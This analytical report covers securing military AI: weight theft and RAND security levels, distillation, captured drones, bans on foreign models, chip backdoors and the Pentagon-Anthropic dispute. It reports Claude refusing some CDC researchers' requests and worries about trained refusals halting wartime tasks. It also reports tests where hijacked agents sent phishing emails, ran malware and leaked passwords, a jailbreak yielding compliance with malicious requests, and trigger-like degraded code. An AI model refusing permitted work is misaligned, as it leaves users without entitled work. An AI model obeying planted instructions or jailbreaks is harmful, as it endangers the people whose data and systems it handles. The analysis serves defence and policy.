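RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods against real targets. Many are mundane. For example, the break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. Its maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update.

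Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, and RAND's team warns in particular about extra copies of a model's weights in less secure places. The Pentagon can run a commercial model on a classified network under armed guard, but the developer usually keeps the same weights on its own computers, and a thief will go for whichever copy is easier to reach.

AI developers have had security lapses. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company began its limited release. The group could then use the model, which gave it much less than the weights would have.

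The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND's team counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The team cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both findings can be true because a model can leak without a break-in. The absence of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most serious state operations they knew of had never become public.

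Almost all of RAND's experts worried about insiders. An intelligence service can bribe or threaten an employee, or help its own candidate get hired. An insider has a password, a badge and a plausible reason to open the files.

### Thefts that reached a court

The best-documented AI case is commercial. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to his personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's AI chips, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. He took designs and methods, and none of the accounts of the case mentions model weights. The first indictment cited more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000.

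During those months a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be in the office while he was in China promoting the company.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese state talent programme only later in 2023. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc,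 disorganized and feeble". On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.

The court found that Ding stole the files but not that he acted for a state, so the case does not establish foreign interference. It is perhaps more worrying for that reason, because a feeble and disorganised thief copied files from one of the world's more security-conscious companies for almost a year, and a trained agent would presumably have done better.

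Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2016 to conspiring with two hackers in China to steal data on military aircraft, including the C-17 transport plane, from Boeing and other contractors. He was sentenced to 46 months in prison. Su knew the industry and told the hackers which people and files to target. The same division of labour would suit the theft of an AI model such as a detector.

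### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security now uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report. Each level describes the attacker a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, login with a second factor |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, reviews by outsiders |
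| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

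The last two levels differ in the attacker's priorities as much as in skill. The leading states can run an SL4-type operation more than 100 times a year, but they reserve the SL5 type for a handful of targets. A model used for wartime targeting could easily be one of them.

The experts agreed closely about the first two levels and much less about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a state's best operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND's team did not intend the scale as a complete standard or a certificate, so a company's claim to meet SL3 is a self-assessment unless an outsider has tested it.

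### Where the leading developers stand

Thiergart's own estimate in May 2025 was that most leading laboratories were at the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well below that. An undated forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, gives a similar assessment of individual companies. It accepts Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2, tentatively places OpenAI slightly above that level, and calls a stronger claim by xAI "very implausible".

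*Closing the AI Security Gap*, published about a year after Thiergart's talk, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It says Anthropic has two measures that resemble SL4: computers that run only approved programs, and a limit on outgoing traffic. But Anthropic enforces the limit in its network, while SL4 requires it in hardware, where an intruder who controlled the software could not switch it off.

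These estimates are informed guesses by individuals, and the move from SL2 to SL3 may be partly because different people made them. Every estimate still places the companies below the security level meant to stop ordinary operations by leading state hackers. The companies' models are now on the Pentagon's classified networks and in its targeting software, which makes them more attractive to those hackers.

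### What the highest level would require

In 2024 RAND's team wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since drafted a description of it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), with advice from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. By 2028 or 2029, they want laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

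Under the draft, the whole development network is physically separate from the internet. The most sensitive weights are kept in enclaves inside that network. Each enclave is confined to a single building and runs only signed software. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. Traffic on cables between two sites passes through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one does not expose it. Nobody enters the most sensitive rooms alone, and phones, cameras and wireless equipment stay outside.

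Some of this depends on products that do not exist yet. Chips have to decrypt data to compute with it, so the draft calls for processors that detect tampering and can erase their secrets. Makers of today's commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to protect against. New chip features take years to design, so the draft starts with whatever has to be ordered earliest.

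Staff are probably the weakest part. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting but leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough against a foreign intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that it can't, because only governments have the necessary counterintelligence services. It also argues that the market won't pay for SL5, because each further layer costs the company more while much of the benefit goes to the public. That argument is hard to fault, though it also suits companies that want taxpayers to share the cost.

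### How long the weights take to leave

A limit on outgoing data works because weights are big. Sending S bytes over a connection of r bits per second takes

t = 8S / r seconds,

since a byte is eight bits. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bytes. At 1 gigabit per second they are gone in 16,000 seconds, about 4.4 hours, so a thief could start after the evening shift and finish before morning. At 10 megabits per second the same theft takes 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days, and the defenders have more than two weeks in which to notice it.

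Honest users might hardly notice the limit, because ten megabits per second is still about 200,000 words of plain text. But researchers who move large files would certainly notice it, as would a company that trains one model across several sites. Some of RAND's experts called the measure extremely useful and cheap, while others said it would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the time from 18.5 days to 4.6, but reduces the model's quality somewhat. An insider can also send the data slowly to avoid notice. Ding's uploads lasted 346 days. Sending 2 terabytes over that period would take an average of only 0.54 megabits per second, about a twentieth of the limit, which can go unnoticed among ordinary traffic. Defenders therefore have to track the total amount of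 data leaving as well as its speed, and compare that total with what the legitimate work should have produced. The limit also doesn't stop an insider from carrying out a disk, so SL5 needs the searches and the two-person rule too.

The limit does little to stop the theft of small secrets. A detector that fits on a drone might take up 50 megabytes, which can be copied out in 40 seconds at 10 megabits per second. Two thousand pages of text would take even less time. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit depends on the model being much larger than its legitimate output, and that other models need other controls. Many specialised military models are probably in that second group, so their owners have to rely on encryption, isolation and keeping the number of copies down.

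### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a company keeps its model's weights safe, a rival can buy access to the model and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The rival's model can learn whatever the answers reveal, such as how the original breaks a programming task into steps or decides which tool to use, but nothing about subjects the rival never asked about. Because the rival does not have the original weights, an attack it computes on the copy has to transfer to the original, so it will usually work less well than one computed on stolen weights.

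The copier also needs a decent model to begin with. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). If the exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, they totalled about 16 billion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, and commercial models are trained on far more. Distillation on this scale can greatly improve chosen skills, but it can't replace the rest of a model's training.

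MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about programming and the use of software tools, according to TechInformed. Anthropic said it caught that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic traced another campaign to Moonshot, partly by matching details in the requests to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff.

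OpenAI made a similar complaint on 12 February in a memo to the House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI also claimed that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. The journal concludes that China's apparent efficiency in building AI did not come from engineering alone.

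These accusations come from commercial competitors of the accused, and the account records behind them are private. The claim of large-scale use of fake accounts seems well supported, particularly since two companies describe similar conduct. It is much less clear how much the Chinese models gained, because only the companies that built them can retrain them without the copied answers and compare the results. People also disagree about how wrong the conduct is, and Lichtenberg (2026) places it in a long debate about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. The accusations do not settle whether the companies acted for the Chinese state, which also matters for national security.

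One of RAND's SL3 measures is to limit the number of questions per account, but a customer distilling a model can get around this by spreading its questions over many accounts. If 16 million exchanges are divided over 24,000 accounts, each account has about 670, which a busy programmer could reach in legitimate use. The developer therefore has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong to one customer, and the customer can keep changing how it hides this.

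For a military buyer, distillation is mainly a risk with general-purpose models. Anthropic warned that distilled copies would lack the original's safeguards and could help with weapons or cybercrime. An enemy could also test prompt injections on a copy before trying them on an assistant that the Pentagon bought from the same developer. A weapon's vehicle detector on a closed network is a poor target for distillation, because an enemy can query it only by putting objects in front of it and watching how the weapon reacts.

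### Captured drones

A closed network does not protect a model carried on a drone that the enemy captures. Armed forces often lose drones, and one recovered largely intact may hold the model's weights, its code and samples of its sensor data. Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in 2011 and later displayed aircraft of the same shape. These lookalikes do not prove that Iran recovered the software, because copying a shape is easier than reading an encrypted chip.

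The first precaution is to encrypt the stored weights, but the drone has to carry the key to fly without a radio link. Engineers can keep the key in memory that loses its contents when the power fails, or erase it when a sensor detects that someone is opening the case. But a battery often survives a crash, and an erasing mechanism that reacts to every hard landing will disable working drones. Even when the key is safe, the weights are unencrypted in the processor while it runs, and a drone's processor can't be guarded the way one in a data centre can.

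Limiting what the enemy gains from a captured drone may be cheaper. A drone sent deep into enemy territory can carry a simpler detector than one that stays over friendly lines. Units can also carry differently trained models, though this may make each model weaker, since dividing the training data among several models had that effect in RAND's earlier experiment. The victim of a network theft may not know that anything was taken, but a drone's owner usually knows when it fails to return. The owner can assume that the enemy has that version of the model and start training a replacement, provided it can deliver the update before the enemy finishes its analysis.

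### Whether stolen weights lose their value

Better models appear every few months, so a sceptic could argue that none of this is worth eight layers of security. That is largely true for office chatbots.

Suppose a model's value to a thief halves every h months. After a delay of t months, the share that remains is

2^(−t/h).

Suppose the half-life h of a general-purpose model's value is six months, which is an invented but plausible figure. The model would then lose only about 7 per cent of its value during a theft that takes 18.5 days, but 75 per cent during one that takes a year. Fast ageing therefore strengthens the case for limiting outgoing traffic, since a limit of half a megabit per second would stretch the 2-terabyte theft to about a year.

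A stolen detector loses value much more slowly if the original stays in service with small changes. If h, the time it takes for the stolen copy to lose half its value, is five years, a year's delay reduces its value to the thief by only about 13 per cent. Training methods also stay useful for longer than the model they produced.

The objection is weakest for a model that can do AI research. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a laboratory close to automating such research. A rival that stole a model like that could use it to build the next one, which would matter more than the stolen copy itself. This is still a forecast, but secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, so a company that waits for proof would be starting too late.

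### Research partnerships and the people who get vetted

Universities do much of the early work on military technology, and many of their researchers have foreign partners. The Pentagon funds what it calls fundamental research, which scientists are free to publish. A rival can read the papers, so a partnership mostly gives it earlier access, practical know-how and contact with people who may later do secret work.

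The Pentagon has not watched these partnerships closely. Its inspector general found in May 2025 that two officials were supposed to oversee more than 27,000 research awards, as Military Times reported. About 80 per cent of the Air Force transactions the inspectors sampled lacked documents that can reveal outside employers or foreign money. The Air Force and DARPA also admitted skipping required annual checks for links to banned foreign talent programmes. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered automated screening, a shared database of grants and a year-long assessment of the damage from selected projects.

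Automated screening finds patterns quickly, but people still have to interpret them. A Republican-led House committee, working partly with AI tools, alleged in September 2025 that the Pentagon had subsidised 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. University representatives found errors in the committee's report. It treated one paper as Pentagon-funded because the paper cited Pentagon-funded work. It also named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays when the laboratory had supported only one. These errors do not refute the whole list, but each such error can put an innocent researcher under suspicion.

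False alarms are likely to outnumber real cases, as with backdoor detectors. If 27 of the 27,000 awards hid a serious problem and the screening wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, it would flag about 1,350 innocent ones. A scientist who comes under suspicion may lose a grant or a career, so a false alarm can do much more harm here than when an engineer sets aside a sound model.

Researchers of Chinese origin have reason to expect most of this scrutiny. Under the China Initiative, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges, according to Military Times. About 30 per cent of the 77 cases concerned academics accused of hiding Chinese partners or funding, though often they had nothing to disclose or no duty to disclose it. The initiative's best-known conviction was of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist not of Chinese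 origin, who had lied to Pentagon investigators about his part in a Chinese talent programme. The Pentagon will not say what criteria its new tools use, calling this its standard practice for threat assessments, so outsiders cannot check the tools for ethnic bias.

The United States also depends on AI researchers and engineers from abroad, whom suspicion might drive away. Of about 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 per cent were still in the country in 2025. But fewer are coming. The share of China-educated authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, who were still in China rose from about 30 per cent in 2019 to 68 per cent in 2025. Better jobs in China, rather than suspicion in America, probably explain much of the change. Thiergart reports that foreign citizens make up a very large share of the technical staff at American AI companies, and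 that some hold posts nobody else could fill. She also considers government clearances too slow for the industry.

Vetting people according to what they can access avoids some of the harm. The SL5 draft sets five tiers based on access to the weights and critical equipment, and reserves interviews of the applicant and referees for the top two. Such a scheme closely scrutinizes the few people who can copy a targeting model, wherever they were born, and places very little scrutiny on a professor who publishes everything. It would also cover an American engineer with gambling debts, whom a check for Chinese co-authors would miss.

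## Foreign models, foreign chips and suppliers who can switch a system off

A rival that already controls a component of a military system doesn't need to break in. Armed forces buy models and chips from suppliers they can't fully inspect. A supplier may have designed the component to work against its user, or a government may compel an honest supplier to alter it later. The supplier may also have a legal right to withdraw or change the component, and do so for its own reasons.

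A foreign supplier has betrayed its customers before. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and sold rigged machines to more than 100 governments, as *The Washington Post* revealed in 2020. Switzerland's neutrality had made the machines look like a safe choice.

A government can compel even a supplier that acts in good faith. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, so a Chinese company can't credibly promise to refuse. The American government can also put pressure on its companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply its model without restrictions.

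A headquarters that loses its targeting software during a war has much the same problem whoever switched it off, even though withdrawal by a domestic supplier isn't foreign interference.

### What section 1532 bans

Congress excluded some Chinese models because of their origin, whether or not anyone has found a fault in them. Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove "covered" AI from its systems, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project that tracks AI laws. The president signed the act on 18 December 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025), so the deadline fell in mid-January. Contractors may not use covered AI in their Pentagon work either.

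Specialists disagree about which models the ban covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* describe a general ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But Kraus (2026) writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the ban covers only DeepSeek and companies linked to its funder, the Chinese hedge fund High Flyer. He writes that the secretary of defense only has to consider issuing guidance on other companies based in or influenced by an adversary nation.

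The narrower reading is probably right. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* defines "covered artificial intelligence" (DeepSeek, High Flyer and its associates) separately from "covered artificial intelligence companies", a much wider group. The second definition would serve little purpose if the ban already applied to everyone. On this reading, section 1532 alone would not stop a contractor from using Alibaba's Qwen, one of the most popular families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

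The secretary can grant waivers case by case for scientific research, training and evaluation, and for national security work such as counterterrorism or counterintelligence. Without waivers, the Pentagon could not study the models its rivals use. Section 6604 separately requires the intelligence agencies to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from national security systems.

A ban by origin means the Pentagon doesn't have to prove that a model has a backdoor, which testers usually can't do. It works less well when a model has mixed origins. DeepSeek has released small models made by training Qwen and Meta's Llama on the outputs of its larger R1 model. An American firm can also download a Chinese model, retrain it and rename it, and a buyer who sees only the new name won't know to ask whether the ban applies.

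### What tests of DeepSeek found

The American government published its main public evaluation in September 2025. In it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When CAISI tested AI agents with prompt injection, those running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than those running on the leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

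When CAISI used a common technique for getting around a model's restrictions, DeepSeek's model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models.

CAISI had an institutional interest in the result. The Trump administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to look for Chinese propaganda in Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the release to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But the security findings fit earlier tests by others. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 harmful requests, and it refused none of them. In the same tests Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, complied 96 per cent of the time, so weak safety training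 probably explains more of the result than the developer's nationality does.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, found in November 2025 that 19 per cent of the programs R1 wrote in response to neutral requests had serious security flaws. When the request mentioned that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. R1 also refused nearly half of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the program in full.

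This resembles a backdoor, since an irrelevant phrase changes the quality of the work. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planted it. Its researchers thought it more likely that training the model to be hostile to certain political topics had damaged its work on anything connected with them. That is plausible, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can change it in unexpected ways. A saboteur would also presumably choose a more valuable target than software for Tibet and aim for a larger effect.

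Only the political restrictions are clearly deliberate. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers train their models to comply. The weak resistance to hijacking could result from haste or a small safety budget. No public test has found a trigger evidently planted in a Chinese open-weight model to harm a foreign military, though current tests could easily miss one.

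### Running the weights at home

People can use DeepSeek's models through its app or website, or download them, and the danger depends greatly on which they do. According to its privacy policy, the company stores app users' data in China. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that Pentagon employees had connected their work computers to DeepSeek's service for at least two days before officials began blocking it. Those employees could have revealed plans in their questions even if the model worked as intended.

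Running the downloaded weights on the user's own isolated computers removes this danger. A file of weights can't send data to China by itself, and DeepSeek can't alter or delete the user's copy. The user still has to check the file for hostile code.

However, the model's trained behaviour comes with the weights. CrowdStrike tested a downloaded copy so that filters in DeepSeek's online service would not affect the results, and it still found the odd behaviour. An easily hijacked agent is just as vulnerable inside a secure military site if it reads a hostile document there. A hidden trigger would also survive the download, although an isolated network limits what a triggered model could do.

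Open weights therefore protect a force well if the maker withdraws the model, but poorly if the maker has sabotaged it. The risks are nearly reversed for an American model that the force can reach only through its maker's servers. The force may have good reason to trust the maker, but it loses the model if the maker closes the account.

### Tampering with a chip

A hardware backdoor is an extra circuit that does nothing until it detects a trigger. Someone could add it to the design, or a factory could add it while making the chip. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with a tiny added component that stored a little electric charge each time the processor carried out an unusual operation. If a program repeated that operation often enough, the charge built up and gave the program full control of the machine. In normal use the charge leaked away, so ordinary tests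 were very unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

One of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for AI has 208 billion transistors. Inspectors can look for a hidden circuit by cutting a chip open and comparing its layers with the design, but this is slow, destroys the chip and doesn't show whether other chips have been altered. If the designer added the circuit, the comparison won't expose it because the chip will match the design.

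A tampered AI chip could leak a model's weights or corrupt its calculations. On an isolated network, it would have trouble getting the weights out, but it could still fail at a chosen moment. The saboteur would need a trigger that could reach the chip through the systems around it, and would have to plant the circuit years before knowing who would buy the chip or how they would use it. Altering firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, would often be easier. The maker can update firmware after the sale, so a government could also compel the maker to change it then.

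No confirmed public case of hardware tampering involves a processor used for military AI. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the American National Security Agency had intercepted network devices on their way to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools in them. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

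### Location checks, shut-off features and Nvidia

American politicians want AI chips to report where they are, because smugglers take them to China despite export controls. One proposed method measures delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that takes t seconds proves that the chip is no further away than

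d = 200,000 × t / 2 kilometres.

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make a distant chip seem near unless someone steals its key.

Unlike a location check of this kind, a licence can switch a chip off. The designer could make the chip work only while it holds a recently signed licence, which the maker or its government could refuse to renew. A military data centre on an isolated network would have trouble obtaining new licences even if nobody wanted to refuse them. Anyone who stole the signing keys could also issue licences to smugglers or, depending on the design, disable chips.

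Owners have already used shut-off features against an army. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and harvesters from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved some of them to Chechnya. The thieves found that someone had locked the machines remotely, CNN reported.

China raised the same possibility about American AI chips on 31 July 2025. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology mature. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in May to require location checks in exported chips.

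Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they contained no kill switches or spyware and never should, because a secret control would be "a gift to hackers". The denial proves little, because Nvidia had billions of dollars of Chinese sales to protect. But the Chinese regulator does not appear to have published any technical evidence for its accusation, which suited a government that wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

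Later events left the question open. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, which shows that a government can follow chips without altering them. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September the *Financial Times* reported that they had told large firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip. In December Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that lets customers check where their own chips are. The company said that the software was optional and could not shut a chip down. The same month President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, which WilmerHale describes as significantly more advanced than the H20. The 2026 defence act did not restrict such exports.

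The American military uses Nvidia's chips too, and most of the best ones are made in Taiwan. If Congress required a remote shut-off in exported chips, the makers might put it in every chip to avoid producing two versions. The Pentagon would then be buying chips with this weakness as well.

### From contract terms to a supply-chain label

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involves no foreign state, but it has become the main test of how much control a supplier may keep over a military AI system. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance, received after 18 months of vetting. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign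 intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

During talks in autumn 2025 about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

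Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If they refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth went further and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that his order had no basis in statute.

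The formal justification came afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract for the Pentagon, wrote a four-page risk memo. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The following morning Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

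Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each law. In California, Lin suspended the first designation later that month. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined on 8 April to suspend the second. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk explained that, for the time being, Anthropic could work for other agencies but not for the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

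### What each side argues

The Pentagon argues that the president and his officers answer for military operations within limits set by law, and that a company's terms of service should not add more. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Officials also feared that the model might refuse a task, or its maker might object, in the middle of an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also pointed to an executive who had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an operation.

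Thayer (2026) makes the argument more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier staying in a critical system while keeping control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then can't be sure what the system will do.

Anthropic bases its case on what the product can do. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and confirmed that it had no objection to the use its executive had asked about. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

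The two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who should decide on them. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Amodei's offer to leave weakens the claim that only a formal designation could protect operations, but the offer would have done little to reassure a commander who depended on Claude in the Iran war.

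### Whether a supplier can alter a model on a classified network

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence in the California case contradicts this for a model that is already installed. Once Anthropic has handed the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, Anthropic can't view the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The installed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new version, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone installs it. A monitor in Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but it can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores.

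The government's argument changed during the case. On 17 March Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off the model around an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version, and that real-time access had never been the Pentagon's real concern.

Any company that supplies a model the Pentagon can't fully inspect, including Anthropic, could technically deliver a poisoned update. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models of this kind, but said the difference was that the department no longer trusted the company. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that Anthropic would commit sabotage.

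Refusals are a separate problem, because a developer can train them into a model before delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its researchers' requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But if a trained refusal stopped a task in wartime, the Pentagon might have to wait for a new version of the model, so its worry about unpredictable behaviour has some basis.

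### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful. On 25 September a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The rulings differ largely because Congress defined supply-chain risk differently in the two laws.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
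|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data, or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The D.C. Circuit majority treated Anthropic's training of Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulation. The training had affected how the product worked, and the company's reasons did not matter, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate an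 installed copy. The majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law also required malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports.

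The courts had largely the same facts but also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless, whereas Lin had refused to excuse similar failures under the other law.

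The majority reads "supply-chain risk" to cover far more than sabotage. Almost every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could probably apply the label to any of them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for a key part of its ruling, although Congress's own words describe different threats. Whichever reading is correct, outsiders can no longer infer from a designation that the government suspects foreign spies or hidden code.

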